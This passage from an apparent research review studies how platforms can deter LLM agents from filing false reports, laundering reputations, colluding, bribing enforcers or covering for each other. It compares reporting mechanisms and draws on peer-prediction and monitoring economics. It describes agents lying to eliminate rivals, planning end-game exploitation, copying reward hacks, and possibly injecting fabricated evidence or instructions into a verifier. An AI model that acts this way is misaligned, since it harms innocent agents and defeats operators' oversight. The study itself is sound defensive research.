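Agents also had little to gain from false reports. With 16 marketing agents competing for 64 votes, removing one raises the average from 4 votes to about 4.3, and all 15 remaining agents share the gain whether or not they filed the report. With 64 agents, the average rises only from 1 to 1.02. In the chatbot environment, removing an average opponent doesn't increase an agent's expected number of wins, since it will face someone else instead, although its place on the leaderboard may improve. If the agents had weighed these gains, they should have filed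 fewer false reports in larger groups, but the rate stayed about the same at every group size. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may benefit agents whenever a platform allows them, or that current models can't adjust their strategy to the strength of the competition. The second explanation fits these figures better.

The behaviour appears in more than one model. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the finetuning with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the bad agents again filed more false than accurate reports in the marketing and chatbot environments and mostly accurate ones in the fishing environment. In the marketing environment, agents finetuned on 20,000 bad examples also filed more false reports than agents finetuned on 10,000.

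### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms that relied on voluntary reports and could impose only one sanction, permanent removal. The mechanisms differed in what had to happen between a report and a removal.

Naive removes every agent that anyone reports. With finetuned bad agents, it removed innocent agents almost as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments. It worked better in the fishing environment as long as the reports were mostly accurate, but when the bad agents had instructions to win at all costs, false reports eliminated most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

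Checked sends each report to a verifier before acting on it. The verifier is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small LLM that costs little to run. It reads the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, then returns 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation. The platform removes the accused only if the score is 1. This protects many innocent agents, but a liar whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty. If the verifier wrongly accepted 5% of false reports, independently each time, an agent that faced one false report in each of 14 rounds would have a 51% chance of removal. The platform also has to pay to check every report.

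Under backfire, the platform removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This stops persistent liars quickly, but it also removes honest agents that misread a rule or whose correct reports the verifier wrongly rejects. The more an honest agent reports, the greater its risk of removal. If the verifier rejects one honest report in five, an honest agent that files five reports has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of staying on the platform, while an agent that ignores every violation it sees runs no such risk.

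RepVote gives each agent a reputation between 0 and 1, based on how its earlier reports fared, and handles a report in four steps:

1. The platform adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused agent.
2. When the suspicion score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the accused agent.
3. If the verifier finds a clear violation, the platform removes the accused.
4. The platform then updates the reputations of all the agents whose reports contributed and resets the suspicion score to zero.

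A new agent starts with a reputation of exactly 2/3, so its first report triggers a check by itself. An agent whose reports keep failing loses this power, and then needs to report the same target repeatedly or have others report it too. The platform responds to a false report only by giving less weight to that agent's later reports, never by removing the agent.

EscRepVote works the same way but lowers an agent's reputation more steeply after each false report. Ye and Steinhardt made this change because the RepVote formula lets an agent offset its lies with true reports.

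### How true reports launder a reputation

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier accepted and f the number it rejected. RepVote calculates the agent's reputation as

(α + v) ÷ (α + β + v + f).

The constants α and β set the starting point, or prior. Ye and Steinhardt chose α = 2 and β = 1, which treats every new agent as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. The formula is symmetric, meaning that a false report counts as much as a valid one.

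An agent can exploit the symmetry by mixing true and false reports. If half its reports are false, its reputation settles at 0.5 and stays there however many innocent agents it accuses. If no more than a third are false, it can keep its reputation at 2/3 or higher, enough to trigger a check with every report. This is reputation laundering, in which an agent uses true reports to preserve the influence of its false ones. True reports would also have been easy to make in these simulations, since half the population was bad. And a true report removes a competitor just as a false one does.

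A penalty factor k makes lying more expensive. The asymmetric formula counts each false report k times:

(α + v) ÷ (α + β + v + k × f).

With k = 3, an agent can keep its reputation at 2/3 only if at most one in seven of its reports is false. But a constant mix of true and false reports leads to a stable reputation, so an agent that lies half the time ends up at 0.25 and loses no more reputation by continuing to lie at that rate.

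EscRepVote removes this floor by making each false report cost more than the last. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on:

(α + v) ÷ (α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).

After three valid and three false reports, the symmetric formula gives (2 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3 + 3) = 0.56. The asymmetric formula replaces the last 3 in the denominator with 9, which gives 0.33. The escalating formula replaces it with 3 + 6 + 9 = 18, which gives 0.21. The gap widens as the agent goes on:

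| Valid and false reports | Symmetric | Asymmetric (k = 3) | Escalating (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 of each | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Limit, if half are always false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that files ten false reports needs 20 valid ones to keep a reputation of 2/3 under the symmetric formula, 60 under the asymmetric one and 330 under the escalating one. If it files 300 reports in all, at most 100, 42 or 9 of them, respectively, can be false. Under the escalating formula, the number of false reports an agent can file while keeping that reputation grows only with the square root of its total reports.

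*DART* (2026) tested a different reputation system for LLM agents and found a similar pattern. One malicious agent's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.06 in two rounds. Two others, which sometimes did honest work, lost theirs more gradually, and the system removed them 9 and 18 rounds later.

Laundering gets an agent the verifier's attention, but an innocent agent suffers only if the verifier then makes a mistake. Ye and Steinhardt's argument against laundering is mainly mathematical. Their agents received no direct feedback on whether reports had succeeded, so they could hardly have managed their reputations on purpose.

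Escalation has a drawback that the 15-round simulations were probably too short to reveal. If a constant share of an agent's reports is rejected, however small, the formula drives its reputation towards zero, whether those reports were lies or honest mistakes. An honest agent with 5% of its reports rejected by the verifier would have a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. On a platform that runs for months, reports from the most diligent agents would gradually stop counting. The platform could let old rejections expire, but that would also help an agent that spaces out its false reports.

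### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested every mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent, and ran each setting eight times. They used GPT-5 mini, which could read each agent's reasoning as well as its actions, to label the actual violators. An agent counted as a violator if it broke a rule at any point in the run. They compared a sample of these labels with those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, and most disagreements were violations that GPT-5 mini had missed.

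They then plotted each mechanism's true positive rate against its false positive rate over the rounds. Both rates start at zero and rise as the platform removes agents, and random removal follows the diagonal. Normalized AUC is the area under the mechanism's curve divided by the area under the diagonal, up to the mechanism's final false positive rate. If the curve is a straight line that ends when the mechanism has removed 50% of violators and 20% of innocent agents, its normalized AUC is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and a score below 1 means that the mechanism tends to remove a larger share of innocent agents than of violators.

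The table gives the average scores, with the best in each setting in bold:

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
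| Chatbot | Finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
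| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports helped in 11 of the 12 settings, where Checked beat Naive. In the twelfth, the two tied to two decimals. Naive scored below 1 in five settings, all of which had prompted bad agents.

Backfire performed best in five settings, more than any other mechanism, but it also produced the worst score in the table. When bad agents were explicitly instructed to abuse reports, they filed so many false ones that removing unsuccessful reporters removed mostly bad agents. In the chatbot environment with finetuned agents, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than both chance and Naive. Ye and Steinhardt point out that mistakes by good agents and errors by the verifier limit how low its false positive rate can go. The reminder to consider reporting may have worsened the result in this environment by leading good agents to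 risk reporting more often. When marketing agents were instructed to win at all costs, Backfire caught about as many violators as EscRepVote by the end but removed roughly twice the share of innocent agents.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. In the other setting it came third, only 0.13 behind the winner. It beat RepVote in ten settings and used the verifier less than Checked did in eight. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect therefore has good reason to prefer it. If false reports are constant and deliberate, Backfire may do better. EscRepVote can also be slower to remove false reporters, because they stay on the platform until another agent catches them breaking a rule. An agent that posts honest advertisements and lies only in its reports could stay permanently.

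The exact ranking is less certain than this pattern. In a smaller test of the penalty factor, with four runs per setting, EscRepVote with k = 3 scored 3.40 against finetuned marketing agents, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment. Against chatbots told to win, the scores for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, which is hard to explain as an effect of k. Ye and Steinhardt attribute such jumps to random variation between runs, and many of the gaps between first and second place are no larger than these jumps. Still, k = 3 was the best choice in six of nine settings and k = 1 in none, which supports a penalty that is heavy from the first false report.

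Normalized AUC measures how well a mechanism distinguishes violators from innocent agents. A mechanism can score highly while removing only a few of either, so an operator can't conclude from a high score that most violators are gone.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. Ye and Steinhardt call enforcement mechanisms "promising levers" for shaping behaviour in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, but "scalable levers" in the abstract of the full paper. "Promising" fits the evidence better, since the largest simulated population had 64 agents.

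### Agents that change sides or plan ahead

In the simulations, an agent was good or bad from the start, and nothing it saw could change its training or prompt. Real agents may be less consistent. In the DeepMind experiment, some agents first refused to cheat and later joined in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that agents that rarely cheat alone mostly do so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and that most copied a cheat even when the record showed it had been rejected. If false reporting spreads the same way, an agent's past reports are a poor guide to whether its next one will be honest. NYU Shanghai's *The Good, the Bad, and the Undecided*, a research project on how harmful behaviour spreads between agents, plans to evaluate reputation systems and peer reporting in simulated societies.

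The proof that EscRepVote prevents laundering assumes that an agent lies at a constant rate. An agent could instead report honestly until near the end and then accuse every rival at once, when it no longer needs its reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed the intentions of simulated LLM sellers that depended on their reputations. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, although nobody had told them to. An agent could also discard a ruined reputation by returning under a new name. Under EscRepVote, an agent with ten valid and ten false reports has a reputation of 0.07, while a newcomer has 0.67. The simulations did not allow newcomers.

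The simulations were probably too harsh in one respect, because half of the agents were bad and few operators would expect that many on a working platform. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) tested a system in which agents rate one another and some give honest peers the lowest possible rating. These slanderers caused almost no false positives as long as they were a minority, because honest ratings outweighed theirs. This safeguard is weaker in RepVote and EscRepVote, where honest agents can only report others or stay silent, so they cannot speak up for an accused peer.

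The rating experiment also showed that ignoring agents with low scores can make liars harder to detect. When the system sent requests to agents at random, it detected liars with an F1 score of 1.00, which means it missed none and raised no false alarms. The score fell to 0.07 when the system sent requests only to agents with good scores, because it stopped collecting evidence about the others. EscRepVote has a milder version of this problem. It updates an agent's reputation only after a check, and agents with low reputations trigger few checks, so an honest agent that made some early mistakes would recover slowly.

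### When the verifier is mistaken or dishonest

Every mechanism except Naive depends on the verifier, and Ye and Steinhardt tested only one. That verifier judged marketing posts without a product description, so it often couldn't tell an invented benefit from a real one. Its mistakes also affect reputations. If it accepts a false report, the platform removes an innocent agent and the liar gains influence, while rejecting a true report keeps a violator on the platform and reduces an honest reporter's influence. A better verifier would help all four mechanisms. It might help Backfire most, since fewer honest agents would lose their places through verifier errors, and the ranking could then change. None of these mechanisms works as intended where no verifier can settle the facts, so rewarding honest reports there requires other methods.

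The bad agents also did not try to manipulate the verifier, a gap that Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge. The verifier reads the reporter's stated reason, so a false reporter could fill it with fabricated evidence or instructions to the LLM. If this worked reliably, EscRepVote would reward it, because each accepted lie would count as a valid report and raise the liar's reputation.

The party that runs the verifier may also be dishonest. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents from three organisations. The agents could commit crimes such as theft and intimidation, and could report each other. In one set of runs, one organisation hosted the platform and cheated. A script filed 55 false reports in the name of the host's agents against innocent agents from the other two organisations, and the host upheld them all. It upheld none of the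 42 complaints that agents filed about real crimes, all of which its own agent had committed.

In another set of runs, each organisation kept its own copy of a signed record of every action. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's found the crime in its copy. The same 55 false reports all failed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected this result from the design and had a stake in it, because two of them created the protocol behind the shared record. The simulation mainly illustrates how much power a single judge has. A shared record is useful only for violations it can prove, such as one agent taking another's money, and it can't prove that an advertisement is misleading.

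An enforcer can be corrupt without controlling the records. In Baltaji and Varshney (2026), *When Transparency Backfires*, LLM agents played a public goods game in which one member, the leader, could fine the others, and they could offer the leader private payments. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free riders that offered bribes, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first. A reputation score for reporters does not protect against this kind of bribery, because the accused pays the judge. *When Transparency Backfires* cites Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms as an attempt to resist hostile agents but does not test them.

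### Why removal makes false reports valuable

Permanent removal is the most severe penalty a platform can impose, and it gives agents a reason to file false reports, because a successful lie eliminates a competitor for the rest of the game. If the platform instead suspended the accused for one round, or showed its posts to fewer users, the liar would gain less and a wrongly accused agent could recover. Ye and Steinhardt suggest these milder penalties for future research, but note that they also weaken the incentive to obey the rules.

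Milder penalties might make Backfire workable. Its main fault is that one rejected report ends an honest agent's participation. A small fine that grew with each rejection would still make persistent lying expensive, but an honest agent could make a few mistakes without losing much. EscRepVote already penalizes reporters this way, except that they lose influence instead of money. No mechanism in the study applied gradually increasing penalties to the accused.

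Reporting was also voluntary, so none of the mechanisms could act on a violation that nobody reported. Ye and Steinhardt propose requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds, or paying small bonuses for reports that the verifier confirms. Compulsory reviews would make it harder for an agent to choose its victims, but they would also produce many more reports about innocent agents, each of which the verifier could get wrong.

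## Can honest reports be rewarded when the truth is unknown?

A platform may have no way to check whether an advertisement is misleading, or may be able to afford an expert's opinion on only a few posts. Economists studied this problem long before LLMs, mostly for product reviews and student grades. They usually solve it by comparing the agents' reports with each other.

### Paying for predictions

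Peer prediction rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) developed it for product ratings in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their numerical example can be applied to two agents, A and B, that review the same advertisements. Half the ads are honest and half are misleading. A reviewer finds an honest ad acceptable 85% of the time and a misleading one 45% of the time. Each agent reports "acceptable" or "violation" without seeing the other's report.

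Paying reviewers for matching reports doesn't work here. Suppose A finds a violation. The ad is now more likely to be misleading, but reviewers miss so many violations that B will still find it acceptable with probability 0.54. A would therefore expect to earn more by reporting "acceptable".

Miller and colleagues have the platform turn A's report into a forecast instead:

1. A reports. If the report is "violation", the platform forecasts that B will report "acceptable" with probability 0.54 and "violation" with probability 0.46. If A reports "acceptable", the probabilities are 0.71 and 0.29.
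2. B reports.
3. A's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to B's actual report:

score of A = ln P(B's report | A's report).

This logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the highest expected score by stating their true beliefs. If B is honest, A can expect these scores, where closer to zero is better:

| What A found | A reports "violation" | A reports "acceptable" |
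|---|---|---|
| A violation | −0.69 | −0.75 |
| No violation | −0.66 | −0.60 |

The top left entry, for example, is 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46. Honesty scores higher for A in both rows, and the same is true for B. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

The platform can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to strengthen the incentive, but the multiplier would have to be large. An agent that examines each ad scores only about 0.024 points more on average than one that reports "acceptable" without looking. If an examination costs one token, a point must be worth more than 40 tokens. If A can gain 10 tokens by getting an innocent rival removed, a point must be worth more than 150. Rarer violations require a larger multiplier. If only 1% of ads were misleading and the reviewers were no more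 accurate, A's finding would carry almost no information about B's, and a point would have to be worth more than 11,000 tokens to cover a one-token examination.

The method also requires the platform to know how common violations are and how often reviewers miss them, and the agents must trust its forecasts. An agent with extra information, such as knowledge of B's habits, may misreport to obtain a better forecast. Finally, what A finds must change how likely B is to make a given report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on LLM-assisted research in economic theory, describes a scheme for honest grading that failed this condition. The scheme scored each grader against a quantity designed to be independent of what that grader had seen, so honesty could not raise the score, and the system's internal reviewer rejected it.

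### Why saying the same thing can pay more

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is reporting "acceptable" every time without looking. When both agents do this, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, on every ad. An agent that switched to "violation" would score ln 0.54, or −0.62, so neither has a reason to switch. Honest agents score lower, averaging −0.63, and also have to examine the ads.

Reporting "violation" every time is also an equilibrium. Each agent would score only −0.78, but an agent that reported something else would score −1.24. In peer enforcement this outcome is worse than silence, because every ad would receive two matching accusations.

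*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why such uninformative equilibria always exist. If nobody else's report depends on what they saw, an agent gains nothing by making its own report depend on what it saw. In several experiments with people, participants reported truthfully, but in one they settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

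Miller and colleagues foresaw collusion. They suggested choosing each agent's partner at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. They also noted that if payments always sum to zero, collusion cannot make all the agents better off. Zero-sum payments remove the shared gain in points, but agents can still save effort by agreeing not to look.

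### Scoring many reports at once

Later mechanisms compare reports on many items, which makes it possible to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. In one that Gao and colleagues describe, by Shnayder and others, an agent's reward for an item is

1 if the two reports match, otherwise 0, minus the chance of a match between reports on unrelated items.

Two agents that always report "acceptable" match every time, but they would also match on unrelated items, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Honest agents in the advertising example match on 62.5% of ads. Each reports "acceptable" 65% of the time, so they would match by chance on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of ads, and each earns 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 per ad.

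The repair fails if the agents can coordinate on something irrelevant that varies from ad to ad. Suppose half the ads contain an exclamation mark, and both agents report a violation whenever they see one. Their reports on the same ad always match, while their reports on unrelated ads match 50% of the time, so each agent earns 0.50. That is over six times the reward for honesty, and it takes almost no effort. In peer grading, students could likewise judge essays by length or formatting. Copies of one model might settle on the same feature without communicating.

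Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee that honest reporting rewards every agent at least as much as any other equilibrium would, if the mechanism uses only the agents' reports, works for any group of three or more, and doesn't require advance knowledge of how the agents' findings are related. Such a mechanism can't distinguish the information it is meant to collect from an irrelevant feature that the agents can also see.

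### Why occasional spot checks can do better

A platform that can obtain a few trusted evaluations can instead check a randomly chosen share of the reports, reward agreement with the trusted evaluator on those, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that a hybrid that uses peer prediction for the unchecked reports needs more checks than this, even though it draws on more information. Their result covers all the applicable peer-prediction mechanisms they knew of.

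To see why, suppose in the advertising example that trusted evaluators are as accurate as honest agents, the platform uses the reward above for both comparisons, and examining an ad costs an agent 0.01.

- With spot checks alone, an honest agent earns 0.08 on each checked ad, and an agent that judges by exclamation marks earns nothing. The effort pays off if the platform checks more than 0.01 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5%, of the ads.
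- With the hybrid, agents that coordinate on exclamation marks earn 0.50 on every unchecked ad. Honesty pays more only if the platform checks more than 86%.

Doubling every payment halves the first figure, but no uniform increase brings the second below 84%. The peer comparison rewards coordination, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. With spot checks alone, an agent's pay also doesn't depend on what other agents do, so honesty is its best choice even if all the others collude.

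Gao and colleagues also used spot checks for peer grading in a large class over three years and found that they worked well. Their theorem sets a demanding standard for peer prediction, however, because it requires honesty to be the most rewarding equilibrium and assumes that agents will find a better one if it exists. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes that the result holds within their model and proposes a way to measure how much spot checking a given peer-prediction mechanism can replace. The saving could be considerable where an expert costs far more than several ordinary reviewers. But if a platform's agents may be copies of each other, it seems safer to assume that they will find a way to coordinate.

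### Tests with language models

Researchers have recently applied peer prediction to LLMs, chiefly to train and evaluate models on questions that their supervisors can't answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps another model, the expert, to predict a third model's answer:

score = ln P(third model's answer | scored answer) − ln P(third model's answer).

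In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step restored most of the accuracy lost in the first. The expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better as a training signal than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model judging the answers directly. In separate tests of how well scores identify deceptive models, LLM judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times larger than the expert.

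Across topics within each subject, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether an advertisement misleads people is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics. With a larger expert of 7 billion parameters, individual scores had a slightly negative correlation with correctness, and direct judging became the better method.

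Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group were deceivers, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium covers only the case of a lone deceiver. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, half the agents were bad.

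Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had several LLMs label another model's answers as correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges, they count how often each combination of labels occurs:

| | Judge 2: correct | Judge 2: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1: correct** | a | b |
| **Judge 1: incorrect** | c | d |

The reward depends on the determinant of this table, ad − bc. Chen and colleagues calculate it for two separate batches of answers and multiply the results, so that the expected reward is never negative. A judge that always gives the same label leaves one row or column empty, which makes the determinant zero, so it gets no reward. They report accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods on standard question sets. They built the judges on different base models and kept their behaviour close to a truthful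 starting point, so the tests don't show whether the reward would make judges truthful if they began by lying. Two judges would get the largest possible determinant if they both labelled answers by an irrelevant feature that split each batch in half.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask an LLM whether two responses come from the same source rather than which is better. An agent that distorts its own information can only weaken the link between its response and other honest responses. They tested this with responses altered to fool the evaluator and measured how often a faithful pair scored above one with a problematic response. Their method achieved 70–77%, while ordinary LLM judges fell to 54–67%, against 50% for chance. But they acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if agents add shared but unhelpful content to their responses, as in the exclamation-mark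 problem.

All three experiments scored answers to questions or tasks. An agent that reports a rival also has a stake in what happens to the rival, and none of the payments in these experiments had to outweigh that stake.

### Who will monitor the monitor?

An operator that cannot verify violations can plant some itself and check whether monitors report them. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check the till against the day's bills. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for each mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the work. Ann therefore secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

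Rahman's general version has a worker and a monitor. With probability q, the principal, who runs the scheme, secretly tells the worker to break the rule. If the monitor reports a violation when the principal arranged one, it earns 1/q. If it reports no violation when the principal arranged none, it earns 1/(1 − q). Any other report earns nothing, and looking costs the monitor 1.

Suppose the principal plants violations in 10% of cases. A monitor then earns 10 for correctly reporting a violation and 1.11 for correctly reporting that there is none. A monitor that looks earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2 on average, which leaves 1 after the cost of looking. A monitor that doesn't look also earns 1 on average, whether it always reports a violation or never does. Slightly larger payments therefore make looking the better choice.

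The monitor earns nothing for reporting a genuine violation, because the principal did not plant it. It still reports the violation if it can't tell genuine violations from planted ones. If the two are equally common, reporting a violation pays 5 on average and keeping silent pays 0.56. The worker's pay depends on the monitor's report, so a worker that breaks the rule without instructions risks losing that pay.

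Rahman's scheme, unlike Alechina and colleagues' token scheme, needs no proof of a violation, because the principal knows which violations it planted. In both schemes, the reward for each violation found must rise as violations become rarer. If the principal plants violations in 1% of cases, it must pay 100 for each correct report of one.

The scheme works only if the monitor doesn't know which violations are planted, and the worker can defeat it by telling the monitor. Rahman shows that payments can remove the worker's motive to volunteer this information but can't stop the monitor from buying it, although adding a second worker makes collusion-proof payments possible. Planted violations must also look real, because an agent that could recognise them would report only those. In the DeepMind experiment, prover-phi suspected that the organisers had planted the problems as a test. A general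 suspicion like that helps, because the agent then has to treat any violation as a possible paid test.

The principal must also keep its promise to pay. After receiving a correct report, it could save money by denying that it had planted anything, so Rahman's main model assumes that the principal's instructions can be verified. A platform could meet this condition by publishing an encrypted list of what it planted in advance and releasing the key later. The monitor should not be the one who pays the worker, because it could then avoid both the effort of checking and the wage by never confirming the work.

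Similar tests are common for human workers. American airport security staff see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk mixes images of known quality into the ones its workers check. A marketing platform could insert deceptive posts that only reviewers see, so no customer is misled.

### Protecting witnesses by responding less sharply

A witness who knows the truth may still keep silent if the accused can retaliate. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) argues that an authority can make retaliation less effective by not acting on every accusation and by sometimes acting without one.

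In one model, an official decides whether to be corrupt, and a witness who sees the decision reports either "corrupt" or "not corrupt" to the authority. The official can't see the report but can see whether the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after accusations, an intervention reveals that the witness accused him. The official can threaten severe retaliation if there is an intervention, and because the threat keeps the witness from accusing him, he never has to carry it out. If the authority also intervenes occasionally after a report of "not corrupt", the official must sometimes punish a witness who didn't accuse him, or the threat loses its force. Having to carry out the punishment leaves him worse off than when the threat alone was enough.

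In one example from the paper, an official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if the authority intervenes when he is corrupt. He also loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to the witness in retaliation. The authority's best policy is to intervene after 50% of accusations and after about 5% of "not corrupt" messages. If the official is corrupt and the witness accuses him, he expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5, which cancels his gain. To silence the witness, he must threaten about 4.3 units of harm, and he would lose 87 by carrying out the threat. The authority still intervenes about 5% of the time, and he then loses both amounts, so his expected loss is 0.052 × (10 + 87), or again about 5. Corruption gains him nothing in either case, so he stays honest.

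If the authority acted on every accusation, it would have to intervene after about 10% of "not corrupt" messages to protect witnesses equally well. Acting on only half the accusations therefore halves the number of interventions against honest officials.

The argument assumes that the authority can commit to random interventions, that the official can commit to retaliation, and that the witness observes corruption at no cost. The simple version also assumes that an intervention doesn't hurt an honest official and that the witness gains nothing from one. Rival marketing agents violate that last assumption. Chassang and Padró i Miquel relax both of the simple version's extra assumptions in their general model and warn that protecting honest witnesses can also help malicious ones. Complaints may then fall while corruption rises. They propose making it safe enough for witnesses to complain, then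 raising both rates of intervention while keeping their ratio fixed. If complaints fall under that fixed ratio, this suggests less corruption.

On a platform for AI agents, the intervention would have to be mild, such as an audit, because a 5% chance of permanent removal in every round would soon eliminate most innocent agents.

### When large penalties weaken corroboration

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows that a severe penalty can undermine the extra credibility that several accusations normally have over one. In its model, a potential offender can commit several offences, each with its own witness. Witnesses risk retaliation and may have private reasons to accuse or keep quiet. The court convicts if it is sufficiently likely that the defendant committed at least one offence, without having to decide which.

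When the penalty is severe, offenders act in a way that makes witnesses' information negatively correlated, so a witness who saw an offence has reason to think that the others saw none. In the extreme case, everyone knows that offenders commit at most one offence to avoid a second accuser, so at least one of two accusations about different offences must be false. A witness who fears retaliation and hopes for support from others also has the least reason to expect that support after seeing a real offence. In the model's equilibrium, reports become uninformative and offences become frequent. Lowering the penalty can make reports more informative and deter more offences.

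Judging each accusation separately also solves the problem. Reports are then highly informative and offences infrequent, even with a severe penalty. RepVote and EscRepVote add up reports about different actions only to decide when the verifier should check, not to convict anyone. A platform without a reliable verifier might use the total to convict, removing any agent that enough others had accused of something. The result depends on offenders anticipating how accusations will add up, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents showed little sign of planning that carefully.

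## Why would agents cover for each other?

An agent that witnesses a violation may stay silent, even with solid evidence and no fear of retaliation, because it can gain more from silence than from reporting. One agent can bribe another to overlook a violation, and two agents that expect to keep meeting can overlook each other's violations without a bribe. Both are forms of collusion, meaning open or tacit coordination that defeats the rules the agents should be enforcing. Language models have also protected other agents that neither bribed them nor asked for help. The difference matters to an operator because a reward for reporting that outbids a bribe may not change the behavior of an agent that nobody bribed.

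### Buying a monitor's silence

The standard account of paid silence comes from the economist Jean Tirole, whose *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes the agent, and a principal employs them both but can't see how hard the agent works. In peer enforcement, the platform is the principal, the witness is the supervisor and the possible violator is the agent.

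In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the two can't make secret deals, the principal can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, so that lying gains the engineer nothing, and pay the worker less when the report is bad. This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A bad report would cost the worker money, so both gain if the engineer understates the faults and they split the money saved. If the principal sees only that the parts arrived, no payment can make the engineer's reports informative, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Supervision regains some value if the principal later learns something about the parts' quality, because it can then tie the engineer's pay to what it learns.

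Most secret rewards are favours rather than money, since a cash payment would be evidence of a deal. A foreman who covers for his workers gets less trouble from them. A defence contractor may hire an official it used to deal with, and can always claim it wanted the official's talent. AI agents could trade votes, good ratings or solutions to each other's tasks.

The principal can prevent such deals by outbidding the violator. *Corruption-free scheme of entering into contract* (2018) gives the rule that the legal payment must at least equal the largest possible bribe minus the cost of transferring it. Suppose a sanction would cost a violator 100, and a side payment keeps only 60% of its value when transferred, because favours are a clumsy substitute for money. The violator would give up as much as 100 to avoid the sanction, but the monitor would receive at most 60, so the principal must pay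 the monitor at least 60 for an honest report. If the principal doubles the sanction to deter more violations, this minimum payment also doubles.

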